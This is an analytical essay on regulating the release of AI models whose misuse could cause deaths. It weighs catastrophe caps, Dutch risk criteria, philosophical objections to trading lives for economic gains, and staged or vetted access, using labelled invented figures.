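The least intuitive finding in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* is that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage is proportional to its productivity. The journal version adds the condition that the damage must be large. A more productive technology offers bigger gains, but it also does more damage wherever society has adopted it and cannot easily go back. An estimate of benefits that assumes faster adoption is always better would be wrong in this case.

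Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt new technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage they cause, and that a rule applied equally to every sector helps but usually doesn't fix the problem. This supports restricting specific uses, such as weapons-related biology, rather than setting a uniform limit on a model.

The case for waiting assumes that society can learn without releasing the technology. Gans (2024) considers the case where people learn about harms only by seeing AI in use. Faster adoption can then be better because it reveals problems sooner, and the argument is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. In the invented example, a year of waiting that taught nothing would lose $0.5 billion.

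Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Developers learn from ordinary use which harmless requests their filters block, and can adjust the filters within weeks. They shouldn't learn about engineered pandemics that way, but laboratory trials like Active Site's and early access for defenders can supply some of the evidence first.

### When the worst cases dominate the sum

The calculations so far have used a known probability of disaster. In 2009, writing about climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some risks the lack of a reliable probability invalidates the whole calculation. He called this result the dismal theorem.

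Weitzman measured wellbeing with the same kind of formula as Jones, in which wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He argued that people can't learn much about extreme events from a short record, so their estimates should give such events a "fat tail", meaning the probability shrinks only slowly as the event gets worse. If the loss grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite. Society should then give up almost anything to reduce the risk, and ordinary gains make no difference. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call this claim provocative and trace most of the debate that followed to the wellbeing formula.

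William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The formula implies that society would pay an unlimited amount to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, such as a collision with a large asteroid. Real societies don't, and people accept small chances of death every day. Nordhaus also argued that societies can learn as a danger develops and change course before it becomes catastrophic.

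Nordhaus is right that the expected harm from AI misuse is not infinite, because an attack cannot kill more people than are alive. Weitzman's point still matters in practice. In the invented figures below, an attack that kills 1,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year. With each tenfold rise in deaths, attacks become five times rarer in one column and 20 times rarer in the other.

| Deaths in the attack | Expected deaths a year, five times rarer each step | Expected deaths a year, 20 times rarer each step |
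|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 80 | 1.3 |
| 10 million | 160 | 0.6 |
| 100 million | 320 | 0.3 |
| 1 billion | 640 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,270 | 20 |

Half of the larger total comes from the worst row, about which there is no evidence. An analyst who stopped the list at 100 million deaths would report 630 instead of 1,270. Both columns fit the same record of small attacks, but their totals differ by a factor of 64, which is enough to reverse most net-benefit verdicts.

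Putting a price on extinction does not narrow the range much. Rheinberger and Treich report that the judge Richard Posner multiplied $28 million per person by a future population of 12 billion to get $336 quadrillion. At that price, a one in a million chance of extinction costs $336 billion. With the OECD's worldwide figure per person and today's population of eight billion, it costs about $22 billion. Even at the lower price, the limit that cost consumers $485 million a year would be worth keeping if it removed a yearly extinction risk of one in 45 million.

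Nordhaus also argues that society can correct its course. This is true for small attacks that use a hosted model, but not for published weights or for a virus that spreads faster than policy can change.

### The Dutch criterion

Cost-benefit analysis normally ignores how deaths cluster. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate this with three problems from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One carries a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another a 50% chance of killing 400, and the last will certainly kill 200. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths, so a standard analysis would justify spending the same amount to remove any of them. Sunstein would address the risk to 200 million people first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the American population would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

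Dutch policy on dangerous industrial sites has used a formula with this preference built in. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a university textbook, gives the limit for one site. The yearly probability of an accident that kills N or more people should not exceed:

0.001 / N²

The maximum allowed probability of an accident is one in 100,000 a year if it kills ten or more people, one in ten million if it kills 100 or more, and one in a billion if it kills 1,000 or more. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the allowed probability 100-fold, so the expected deaths allowed from an accident fall as the accident gets bigger.

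A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a way to set such a line that takes benefits into account. The method limits a country's yearly expected deaths from an activity, plus three times the standard deviation (a measure of how much the toll varies from year to year), to 100 times a policy factor. The factor is 100 for mountain climbing, which people choose and enjoy, and 0.01 for a factory whose neighbours did not choose it and gain nothing from it. Benefits influence the threshold but play no part in judging a particular site. With a factor of 0.03 and 1,000 sites, the method gives exactly the industrial formula, and a factor ten times higher would allow accidents 100 times as often.

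The formula has always been a guide rather than a binding limit. According to TU Delft, authorities must justify their decision about a site whether it is above or below the line. An evaluation found that the chart of accident sizes and probabilities did not match how officials and residents think about danger, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing from the Dutch safety network LPVL. The Netherlands therefore planned to replace the group-risk assessment with maps of the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The law containing the change took effect on 1 January 2024, according to Boeve and Groothuijse's *Kroniek van het omgevingsrecht* (2024).

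For an AI catastrophe that killed a million people, the Dutch formula would allow a yearly probability of one in a quadrillion, which no developer could demonstrate. Even at 50 deaths, it is 500 times stricter than the British limit of one in 5,000. If a regulator started from that British limit and reduced the probability in proportion to the number of deaths, a disaster killing a million people would be allowed once in 100 million years. If the regulator reduced it in proportion to the square of the deaths, the limit would be once in two trillion years. The case for requiring a lower probability for larger disasters is sound, but the regulator has to choose how much lower, and can't settle that for AI by using the Dutch figures.

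Criteria of this kind can also misjudge the total harm. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such criteria are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. A plant whose only serious hazard is an accident that kills 100 people fails if the accident's probability is 10% above the Dutch line. A plant that stays 1% below the line for accidents that kill ten, 100 and 1,000 people passes, though it would kill about ten times as many people on average. Evans and Verlander prefer to give each accident a weight based on its size and minimise the weighted total.

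### Deaths caused by delay and by caution

Opponents of a strict limit make the serious argument that caution also leads to deaths. An analysis that counts the victims of an attack should also count the patients who die because a treatment arrived late. In Jones's optimistic case, AI halves a death rate of 1% a year, so a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.5% of the population, or 40 million people worldwide. If only people alive today matter, the delay must lower the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point to be worthwhile.

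That figure applies to a delay of all medical progress from a transformative AI. A limit on one capability would delay less. If AI would make vaccination 1% more effective and save 31,000 lives a year, as assumed earlier, a six-month delay would lead to 15,500 deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it removed at least a one in 645 chance of an attack that would kill ten million people. If vetted scientists could use the model during those six months and deliver 90% of the benefit, the break-even chance would be one in 6,450.

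The age of the people who die also matters if the regulator counts years of life instead of lives. Kearsley values a year of life at $611,000, using a 3% discount rate. A treatment that gives a patient ten more years is worth about $5.2 million, compared with $14.1 million for a typical death prevented. Counting years of life reduces the cost of delaying drugs for diseases of old age, but not of delaying childhood vaccines.

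Strong aversion to catastrophe can also increase the expected number of deaths. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first would remove a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster that kills ten million people, which is ten expected deaths a year. The second would prevent 100 ordinary deaths every year. A government that weights each disaster by the square of its death toll would choose the first programme by a huge margin and let an average of 90 more people die each year.

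Surveys suggest that the public might not approve of giving extra weight to catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies in which people chose between risks to others, and found more evidence against aversion to catastrophe than for it. When researchers asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and only 20% thought the single accident was worse. In a widely cited series of experiments, at least 70% of participants preferred a gamble on a large loss of life to a certain smaller loss.

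These surveys are weak guidance for a pandemic. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. People also become less sensitive to each additional death as the numbers grow, so their answers may reflect difficulty imagining large losses more than considered judgment. A survey about nuclear accidents did find aversion to catastrophe. Sunstein has argued that rich countries spend too much on preventing unlikely disasters, because the public overestimates dreaded events, but also that the very largest disasters deserve extra weight.

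Many regulators combine the two approaches. According to Rheinberger and Treich, they first discard options that exceed a limit on the size and frequency of accidents, then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. A catastrophe cap is this kind of limit. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits lack a good theoretical basis, and the choice of a cap is still a judgment. But a cap can rule out gambles whose expected value depends mostly on guesses about the worst case, and regulators can use the net-benefit rule for the ordinary ones.

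## Objections to trading lives for gains

The net-benefit rule can allow any number of deaths if the gains are large enough, and many philosophers and lawyers think that is wrong even when the figures are accurate. Some object to adding up small gains across many people, or to putting a price on life. Others object to exposing people to a risk they never accepted. Arguments about consent and responsibility also count against the net-harm rule, even though it subtracts only lives saved.

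### The transmitter room

The best-known example against adding up small gains comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left to run. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon concludes that they should free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

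Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the passage and writes that it fails as an appeal to common moral convictions. A commenter on the post points out that Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, which may explain people's reactions better than any rule about numbers.

*Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon, 2025) restates and corrects the theory behind the example. On this theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and the objection has to come from how the principle affects that person's own life. Each viewer would lose fifteen minutes of football, a weak complaint next to an hour of agony, and a million viewers do not have a stronger complaint because no single person suffers all the losses.

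In 1998 T. M. Scanlon compared only the strongest complaint on each side. He now calls this a mistake, because it gave no good reason to save five strangers on one rock instead of one stranger on another. In his revised view, equal claims cancel one for one, so the lone stranger's claim cancels that of one of the five, and the other four claims are the reason to save the larger group.

Scanlon thinks the viewers' claims still cannot be added together to outweigh Jones's, because a moment's enjoyment is not relevant when someone is in great pain. Relevance also depends on the relationships between people. Viewers may have paid for uninterrupted coverage, so the company should do routine maintenance when few of them are watching. Jones's pain releases the company from that obligation, which leaves the viewers with no claims to add. Scanlon has no general test of relevance, and he knows of no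 satisfactory account of when many small burdens outweigh a few large ones.

In the invented example from the first section, misuse at level B kills 160 people and the model's defensive uses save 90 others. If all these people have equal claims, 90 on each side cancel and 70 remain, which is the net-harm calculation. Level C also brings $20 billion in other gains. Shared equally among eight billion people, that is $2.50 each, and nobody could object to losing $2.50 as strongly as someone else could object to dying. Scanlon's theory therefore supports the net-harm rule over the net-benefit rule, if a death the model makes possible and a death it averts are equal claims.

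### Norcross and the speed limit

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, and its main drawback would be slower journeys. Few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Anyone who does think so has to explain why the limit should not be 40 or 30, or why private cars should be legal at all.

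He also argues by small steps that some number of mild headaches is worse than a death. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up through mutilation to death. An opponent has to say which step fails. If it is the last one, from mutilation to death, then a single death must be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone alive.

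Norcross then looks for a moral difference between accepting road deaths and killing an innocent person to cure a vast number of headaches. He considers eight possible differences and rejects them all. One is that nobody can identify the victims of a higher speed limit. He replies that anonymity does not make a killing any better, and gives the example of a governor who uses a hydrogen bomb to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York, so that nobody can ever learn who they were.

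Consent is another possible justification for the deaths that higher speed limits cause, since voters choose the government that sets the limit. But some of the victims are children, and only about 39% of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, in which speed limits were not an issue. Some victims also get no benefit from fast roads, because they never travel by car and die from the extra pollution. Similarly, an AI-assisted attack could kill people who had never used the model.

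Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that Norcross's main argument rests on a false assumption and that the analogy with speed limits is dubious. Even if the analogy holds, it does not fully support the net-benefit rule. Most people who run a small extra risk on a fast road also get a faster journey. They can accept the higher limit because each of them benefits overall, without adding together different people's convenience.

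### Counting only serious claims

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed a view between these two. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, illustrates it with a health manager who can either save one young adult from death or spare many people a lesser harm. Voorhoeve thinks the manager should help the larger group if the lesser harm is paralysis of the legs and the group is big enough, but should save the young adult if the lesser harm is a day's mild headache, however many people would have one.

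In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophy mailing list, 63.9% gave this pair of answers. Another 31.2% would save the one life in both cases, and only 4.1% would save the larger group in both if it were large enough. Voorhoeve notes that the sample doesn't represent the public or philosophers in general.

His test is whether a person may morally put their own claim ahead of a stranger's life. Someone about to lose the use of both legs may use a scarce medicine on himself instead of giving it to a dying stranger, but someone about to get a headache may not. The manager adds up the claims that pass this test according to their strength and ignores the rest, however many there are.

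Critics point out that the view can make a choice depend on an option that nobody takes. Suppose a manager can save either a thousand people from paralysis or a billion people from losing a finger, and the fingers outweigh the paralysis, so the manager should save the fingers. If the manager can also save one person from death, the fingers no longer count, because a finger is too small a loss to set against a life. The manager should now prevent the paralysis, even though the dying person still gets no help.

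Voorhoeve replies that promises work the same way. A man with a spare room may leave it empty. If he has promised it to a friend, he may no longer leave it empty, but he may give it to an asylum seeker who needs it more. Even if he breaks the promise, it still rules out leaving the room empty.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that every public health system treats minor ailments while some patients with fatal illnesses go untreated. Voorhoeve answers that a cold occasionally turns into a deadly lung infection, and that taxpayers may pay more for a system that also treats small complaints. In Oregon in 1990, when the two kinds of treatment did compete directly for money, officials ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

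When the gains are lives saved, his view leads to the net-harm calculation, except that paralysis and other grave injuries would also count on both sides, whereas the invented example counts only deaths. When the gains are money, an analyst would have to find out who receives it, which a single figure for B does not show. None of level C's $20 billion would count if everyone received $2.50, but some might if a million poor families received $20,000 each, because that sum can pay for an operation or keep a child in school.

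Applying the view to AI also requires a further argument, because Voorhoeve limits his to natural harms and to choices whose results are certain. Misuse is a crime, and nobody knows in advance who will suffer from it.

### Chances before the event and deaths after it

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues from judgments about risk. He thinks it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. He also thinks it is better for the five million to run that risk than for them all to have a bad headache for a day. Together these judgments imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

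The second judgment is plausible because each person would accept the risk to get rid of their own headache. Philosophers call this judging a policy ex ante, by people's prospects beforehand, rather than ex post, by what happens to them. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante approach, under which a risky policy is acceptable if it can be justified to each person in light of that person's own chances. The number of deaths still matters, because a policy that kills fewer people gives each person better odds, but nobody has to add one person's claim to another's. By this standard, RotaShield was easy to justify in a poor country, since it would have improved every infant's chance of survival.

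Level C also does well by this standard if everyone shares equally in its gains and risks. With 450 net deaths a year among eight billion people, each person has a one in 18 million chance of dying because of the model. At $13 million a death, that risk costs each person 73 cents, against a gain of $2.50. This is the net-benefit calculation divided by the world's population. *Contractualism and social risk* was meant to avoid adding up gains and losses across people, but *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that an approach based only on expected outcomes may end up recommending ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

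The two approaches can differ when gains and risks fall on different people. Suppose that two billion people use the model and gain $10 each, while the other six billion gain nothing and bear the same 73 cents' worth of risk. Frick calls such conflicts "competitive" before the event. If money measures the strength of a claim, a user who would lose $10 under a ban has a stronger complaint than a bystander who would bear 73 cents' worth of risk if the model were released. Judging by prospects then favours release, and protects bystanders only if the risk to some of them is much greater. A risk of one in 10,000, for example, would be valued at $1,300 a year per person, far more than a user's $10.

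Judging by outcomes changes the comparison. If misuse kills about 700 people every year, somebody is practically certain to die, though nobody can say who, and no user's $10 gain compares with that person's loss of life. But the same reasoning would condemn most public policy, including roads and power stations, as *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* notes. The reasoning is less troublesome when the gains are also lives. The 250 people whom defenders save at level C have complaints as strong as the victims', so an analyst who judges by outcomes and counts the people on each side arrives at the net-harm calculation.

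Suikkanen argues in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that both approaches have other difficulties. If a policy is judged by people's prospects, it may become unjustifiable once officials can name the person who will die, because that person's prospects are then terrible. But the death toll is the same, and whether officials know the victim's identity should not matter. Suikkanen suggests counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. For AI, exposure to a possible attack would then count as a burden even in a year without one.

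An estimate of a person's prospects also has to cover more than one release. Scanlon observes that tiny effects from many people's actions can add up to a serious burden on one person. Someone exposed to forty models like C would have a one in 440,000 chance of dying from them each year, and could object to that risk even if each developer's share of it was trivial.

### People who bear the risk and gain nothing

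The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sets a stricter condition in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that other considerations can override. The exposure is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A pedestrian can accept the danger from other people's cars because ambulances and delivery vans also use the roads, but not merely because drivers gain more than pedestrians lose.

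Some people who never use an AI model would meet this condition, because they may get a vaccine it helped design or a software update that fixes a flaw it found. A patient at a hospital that installs updates late would not, because the patient gains little from the model's defensive uses and attackers can still use the model against the hospital.

This is also a problem for the net-harm rule. Suppose that all of level B's 160 misuse deaths occur in countries with weak defences, and all 90 averted deaths in countries with strong ones. The net total is 70 deaths, below the threshold of 100, so B passes. But the model only increases the danger to people in the countries with weak defences. A regulator who accepted Hansson's condition would subtract averted deaths only within each group. If half the world's population lived in the countries with weak defences, their share of the threshold would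 be 50 deaths, and B would exceed it by 110.

Consent is harder to obtain. Customers accept a developer's terms of use, but the likely victims of an epidemic or a power cut have agreed to nothing, and Norcross's replies on speed limits show that a general election would do little to establish their consent. The gross-harm rule, with a threshold of 100, also accepts up to 100 deaths a year among people who were never asked. Only a threshold of zero, like that of the Delaney Clause, avoids imposing any risk without consent, and it would forbid almost everything.

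Compensating the victims is a more practical answer. The net-benefit rule requires gains large enough to cover the losses, but it does not require anyone to compensate the people harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging policies only by people's prospects beforehand cannot explain why the eventual victims should receive reasonable compensation. If the policy was justifiable to them beforehand, they seem to have no complaint when they are unlucky, but most people think they do.

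At level C, paying $13 million for each of the 700 people killed would cost $9.1 billion a year and leave $10.9 billion of the other gains. The payments would have to cover all 700 deaths, not just the net 450, because the 250 people whom defenders saved are different people. Compensation would also be hard to arrange, because investigators often could not prove which model an attacker had used, and murder victims cannot receive the money. If the 700 deaths a year were an average from one attack killing seven million people every ten thousand years, the bill for that attack would be $91 trillion. No developer or insurer could pay that, so a promise to compensate victims is credible only for smaller attacks.

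### Harm that a criminal does

When a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the developer has neither killed anyone nor intended a death. The same is true when the developer withholds a tool that would have stopped the attack. The net-harm rule treats the two cases as equal, so preventing one death makes up for enabling another. Many people would say that providing a tool used in an attack is worse than withholding one that would have stopped it.

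The criminal's guilt does not settle the question, because a criminal commits the murder in both cases. It also does not clear the developer of blame. A shopkeeper who sells poison to a man who has just said he plans to commit murder shares the blame, though the murderer is no less guilty. A developer's share plausibly depends on how clearly it could foresee the misuse, how much its model helped, and how easily it could have prevented the harm.

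Norcross's speed-limit argument bears on how much the difference between enabling harm and failing to prevent it could matter. If killing is worse than letting die only by some proportion, saving enough lives can still outweigh a killing. If one killing is worse than letting any number of people die, the results are absurd. In his example, a bomb will destroy all life on Earth if it detects a human being in Disneyland at noon, and a man named Dick has wandered in. A sharpshooter can save everyone else only by shooting him. Even a firm believer in the distinction between killing and letting die should not want her to hold her fire, since Dick would die in the explosion anyway.

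An averted death could therefore count for less than an enabled one, but it should count for something. Level B would enable 160 deaths and avert 90, so it meets the limit of 100 only if each averted death counts for at least two-thirds of an enabled one. A regulator who gave averted deaths half weight would get 115 and reject B. The gross-harm rule gives them no weight, which is hard to defend on moral grounds alone when a model would save far more people than it endangered. The better defence is that developers may exaggerate how many lives their models save.

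Failing to help can also be seriously wrong. Norcross describes a man who lets a baby drown because stopping would make him miss a train and lose the chance to cure a town's headaches. He neither kills the baby nor wants it dead, yet most people would condemn him. A developer that could protect hospitals by vetting them for a few thousand dollars, but did not bother, would be in a similar position. It would have more of an excuse if it could help only by publishing the model's weights.

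Scanlon holds that what people owe each other depends partly on the assurances they have given. A developer that has promised a water company early access owes it more than it owes a stranger, though a serious danger to other people could override the promise.

Scanlon's remarks on pollution also apply to the excuse that competitors will enable the harm anyway. He thinks that when many people together cause a harm that no rule yet prevents, each should make some effort to get a rule established, as well as behaving well themselves. They might, for example, publicly announce that they are willing to follow one. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations and legislative proposals are efforts of this kind. But Scanlon does not specify how much effort is enough, and a company can recommend a rule while continuing to profit from its absence.

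### Whether a life can have a price

The net-benefit rule depends on cost-benefit analysis, which the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman call a deeply flawed method that repeatedly gives biased and misleading results (*Pricing the Priceless*, 2002). In their view, life and health have no meaningful price, and a government that assigns one in effect creates a market in lives without asking the people affected.

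One objection comes from writing about pollution, where the cost of a filter is easy to find but the value of a healthy lung is not. In a net-benefit account of AI, the gains from releasing a model, such as subscriptions and hours of work saved, are easy to put numbers on, while the harms from misuse are hard to quantify. Leaving out whatever has no price would therefore favour release.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends putting a price on risks to life. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2013) begins with "Easy Cases", in which the people a rule protects also pay for it. A safety rule makes workers worse off by their own judgment if it cuts each worker's pay by $300 to remove a risk they would pay only $100 to avoid. Both their welfare and their freedom to choose are reasons against such a rule. In these cases the value of a statistical life only summarizes what the protected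 people would pay to reduce their own risks.

Misuse of AI is rarely an Easy Case, in which the people protected also pay for the protection. A capability limit protects everyone an attacker might reach, but the main burden falls on people who would have used the restricted capability. A bystander who would pay only a few cents for protection does not have to pay even that, so respect for the bystander's choices is no reason to refuse the limit. This also weakens the argument for assigning a lower value to poor people's lives because they would pay less for safety. That argument is meant to spare them the expense of protection, but most of the burden of a capability limit would fall on other people.

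Another objection concerns the source of the prices put on lives. Sunstein explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that the EPA's figure at the time, $6.1 million, came mostly from studies of how much workers are paid to take real risks and how much consumers pay to avoid them. Someone who takes higher wages for a dangerous job has chosen the risk, but the victim of an engineered virus has not, so the wage is weak evidence of what the victim would accept.

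Someone can reject market prices and still accept some trades between safety and money. Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding serious physical harm has priority over providing benefits, because injury leaves people unable to pursue most of their aims. American safety law often requires more precaution than a cost-benefit test would.

A regulator could express such a priority by multiplying the value of a death before comparing it with economic gains, as British regulators do when comparing it with the cost of precautions. Level C would still pass if each of its 450 net deaths counted for three times $13 million, but would fail at four times. This is still a net-benefit rule, so Heinzerling and Ackerman would presumably object to it. But it requires economic gains to exceed the harm by a wide margin, which a regulator can state publicly.

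### Which objections reach the net-harm rule

| Objection | Against net benefit | Against net harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small gains to many people cannot add up to a life | Yes | No, because the gains are also lives |
| Lives have no price | Yes | No, because the rule uses none |
| Somebody will certainly die | Yes, when the gains are money | Weakly, because others would certainly die without the model |
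| Victims may get no share of the gains | Yes | Yes, when the model saves different people |
| Victims did not consent | Yes | Yes, and against gross harm too |
| Enabling a death is worse than failing to prevent one | Yes | Yes, when both count equally |

Someone who accepts the first two objections has to leave most economic gains out of the comparison, however large they are. The objections that apply to the net-harm rule mostly call for changing how a regulator subtracts averted deaths from enabled ones. Suppose that only 60 of the 90 deaths averted at level B are among the people exposed to the added danger, and the regulator counts only those. Net harm is then exactly 100, the most the rule allows, so B passes. If the regulator also gives an averted death less weight than an enabled one, B fails, even though lives saved still count.

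## Setting the limit and checking the account

A regulator can apply the three rules in order, starting with the checks that don't require estimating benefits. Benefits are easy to exaggerate, so it helps to settle the clearest cases before estimating them.

1. Fix the scope of the account and its baseline.
2. Set a catastrophe cap.
3. Find out whether restricted access can keep most of the benefits.
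4. Subtract averted harm only where defences are in use before the attack.
5. Compare the remaining gains with the remaining harm.
6. Record the assumptions.
7. Have an outsider review them.

A company that sets its own limits could follow the same steps.

### Scope and baseline

The account has to cover the same harms, period and places as the threshold, because one that covers fewer harms counts only part of the risk the threshold is meant to limit. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, for which regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later adopted a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. If an AI regulator chose a threshold of 100 deaths a year for all misuse, then applied it separately to cyberattacks, biological weapons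 and chemical weapons, it would accept up to 300 deaths a year.

Benefits need the same scope as harms, so the account should include only the gains that depend on the restricted capability.

A mistake in the baseline distorts every later figure. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later assessments of the same rules. Forecasters often misjudged how much a rule would achieve, partly because their baselines were wrong. The 1999 version of the paper gives a hypothetical example in which 100 plants each emit 100 units of pollution a day, and a rule that costs $20 million cuts each plant's emissions to 25. If the plants had really been emitting only 50 units each, the rule would achieve a third of the expected reduction at three times the cost per unit. Similarly,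 a limit on a new AI model prevents less harm than expected if attackers already have a model that is just as good.

The regulator can ask for two figures, one measured against a fixed date and one against the present. In the earlier example of five models that each add 40 deaths a year, the account for the fifth would show 200 deaths against the fixed date and 40 against the present. The larger figure shows that the industry has passed a threshold of 100, and the smaller one shows how many deaths a year withholding the fifth model would prevent. Neither baseline should include models that competitors have yet to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that if these were included, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

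### The catastrophe cap

Suppose 50 of the 160 misuse deaths at level B in the invented example come from a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills five million people. At level C, 500 of the 700 misuse deaths come from a 1-in-10,000 chance of the same attack. If the regulator caps the yearly chance of such an attack at 1 in 100,000, B is at the cap, but C is at ten times the cap, so nobody may release C openly, however large its gains.

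This one attack accounts for most of C's expected harm. Without it, misuse of C would kill 200 people a year and defenders would save 250. An analyst who left the attack out because nothing like it has ever happened would conclude that C saves lives on balance.

Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. A regulator could add a margin by comparing the cap with the high end of the estimated range. B would then fail if experts thought the chance could be even slightly above 1 in 100,000, so its developer would have a reason to pay for tests that narrow the range. The regulator also has to decide whether the cap applies to each model or to all models combined. Ten developers with models like B would produce a combined chance of about 1 in 10,000, the same as C alone.

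### Restricted access

Suppose that giving C only to vetted users would remove 90% of the misuse and keep 80% of the benefits.

| | C open to everyone | C for vetted users only | Added by opening C to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse deaths | 700 | 70 | 630 |
| Deaths averted | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Net deaths | 450 | −130 | 580 |
| Other gains | $20 billion | $16 billion | $4 billion |
| Net benefit | $14.15 billion | $17.69 billion | −$3.54 billion |

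With vetted access, C adds 70 misuse deaths and passes even the gross-harm rule, so the regulator does not have to rely on any estimate of what defenders achieve.

Whether C also meets the cap depends on which attackers the vetting stops. If vetting cuts every kind of misuse by 90%, the chance of the large attack falls to 1 in 100,000, which just meets the cap. But vetting may stop petty criminals more reliably than trained groups. If it removed 95% of the ordinary misuse and 88% of the risk of the large attack, the total would still be 70 deaths, but the chance of the large attack would be 1.2 in 100,000, and C would exceed the cap.

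A developer may also be able to restrict skills instead of users. Thinking Machines Lab, a company that builds open-weight models, suggests that skills such as sorting reported flaws, detecting intrusions and hardening systems help defenders more, while skills such as writing exploits and evading detection help attackers more. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on questions such as whether training can improve the defensive skills while barely improving the offensive ones. If it can, a developer could give everyone the defensive skills and reserve the rest for vetted users. For now this is only a hypothesis. A developer can already keep a model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences on their behalf.

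### Defences already in use

At level B, the result under the net-harm rule depends on defenders preventing 90 deaths. If they finish installing their tools six months after attackers start using the model, they prevent only about 45 deaths in the first year. Net deaths are then 115, and B fails. The account should therefore count each defence's benefit from the day it is in use. A model that fails at first may pass later without being changed.

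The regulator may also need to count each exposed group separately, as Hansson's condition requires. Safety regulation has precedents for this. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for particularly vulnerable groups, such as people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab says it wants to decide whether to release a model's weights by asking both whether the model is safe and whether "the ecosystem" around it is ready. Readiness means several layers of defence, such as organisations patching their systems early or catching attacks in progress, and researchers developing tools that use AI to strengthen defences on a large scale.

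The company recognises that defenders need capable models, but that every expansion of access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. It therefore proposes stages such as monitored access, customisation on the company's own servers and the vetting of defenders. At each stage, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that developers share more capable models under the right conditions, and withhold or restrict them where there are credible threats of misuse.

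So far Thinking Machines Lab has relied more on the question about the model than on the question about society. For its first Inkling models, it asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst capabilities, and concluded that they were unlikely to add such risk. It also considered whether the models would make harmful capabilities easier to use, because it did not think staying behind the frontier was enough. This approach was reasonable for models of modest ability, but the baseline rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger open model.

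In November the company offered its next model, Inkling 2 Small, on its own platform first. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said that the weights would probably follow a week later, after outside safety testing. A week may be long enough to finish testing a model, but it gives defenders little time to prepare, since the median organisation takes 43 days to patch a flaw. This short delay matters less for a model behind the frontier than it would for one like C.

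A regulator could make the readiness test stricter by attaching figures to it, such as the share of hospitals that install critical updates within two weeks. B passes the net-harm rule only if defenders avert at least 60 deaths a year, so the regulator could permit its open release once adoption reaches the level at which the risk model predicts 60 averted deaths a year.

### The remaining gains

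Once vetted access is available, it is the useful baseline for judging open release. Compared with vetted access, opening C to everyone would add 630 misuse deaths, avert 50 more deaths and bring another $4 billion. At $13 million each, the 580 net deaths would cost $7.54 billion, so open release fails the net-benefit rule too. C passed that rule earlier only because it was compared with having no C at all.

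This verdict depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. Opening C would pass the net-benefit rule at any value below about $6.9 million per death, and the OECD's worldwide average is $2.7 million. At the OECD figure, only the cap and the threshold would keep C restricted.

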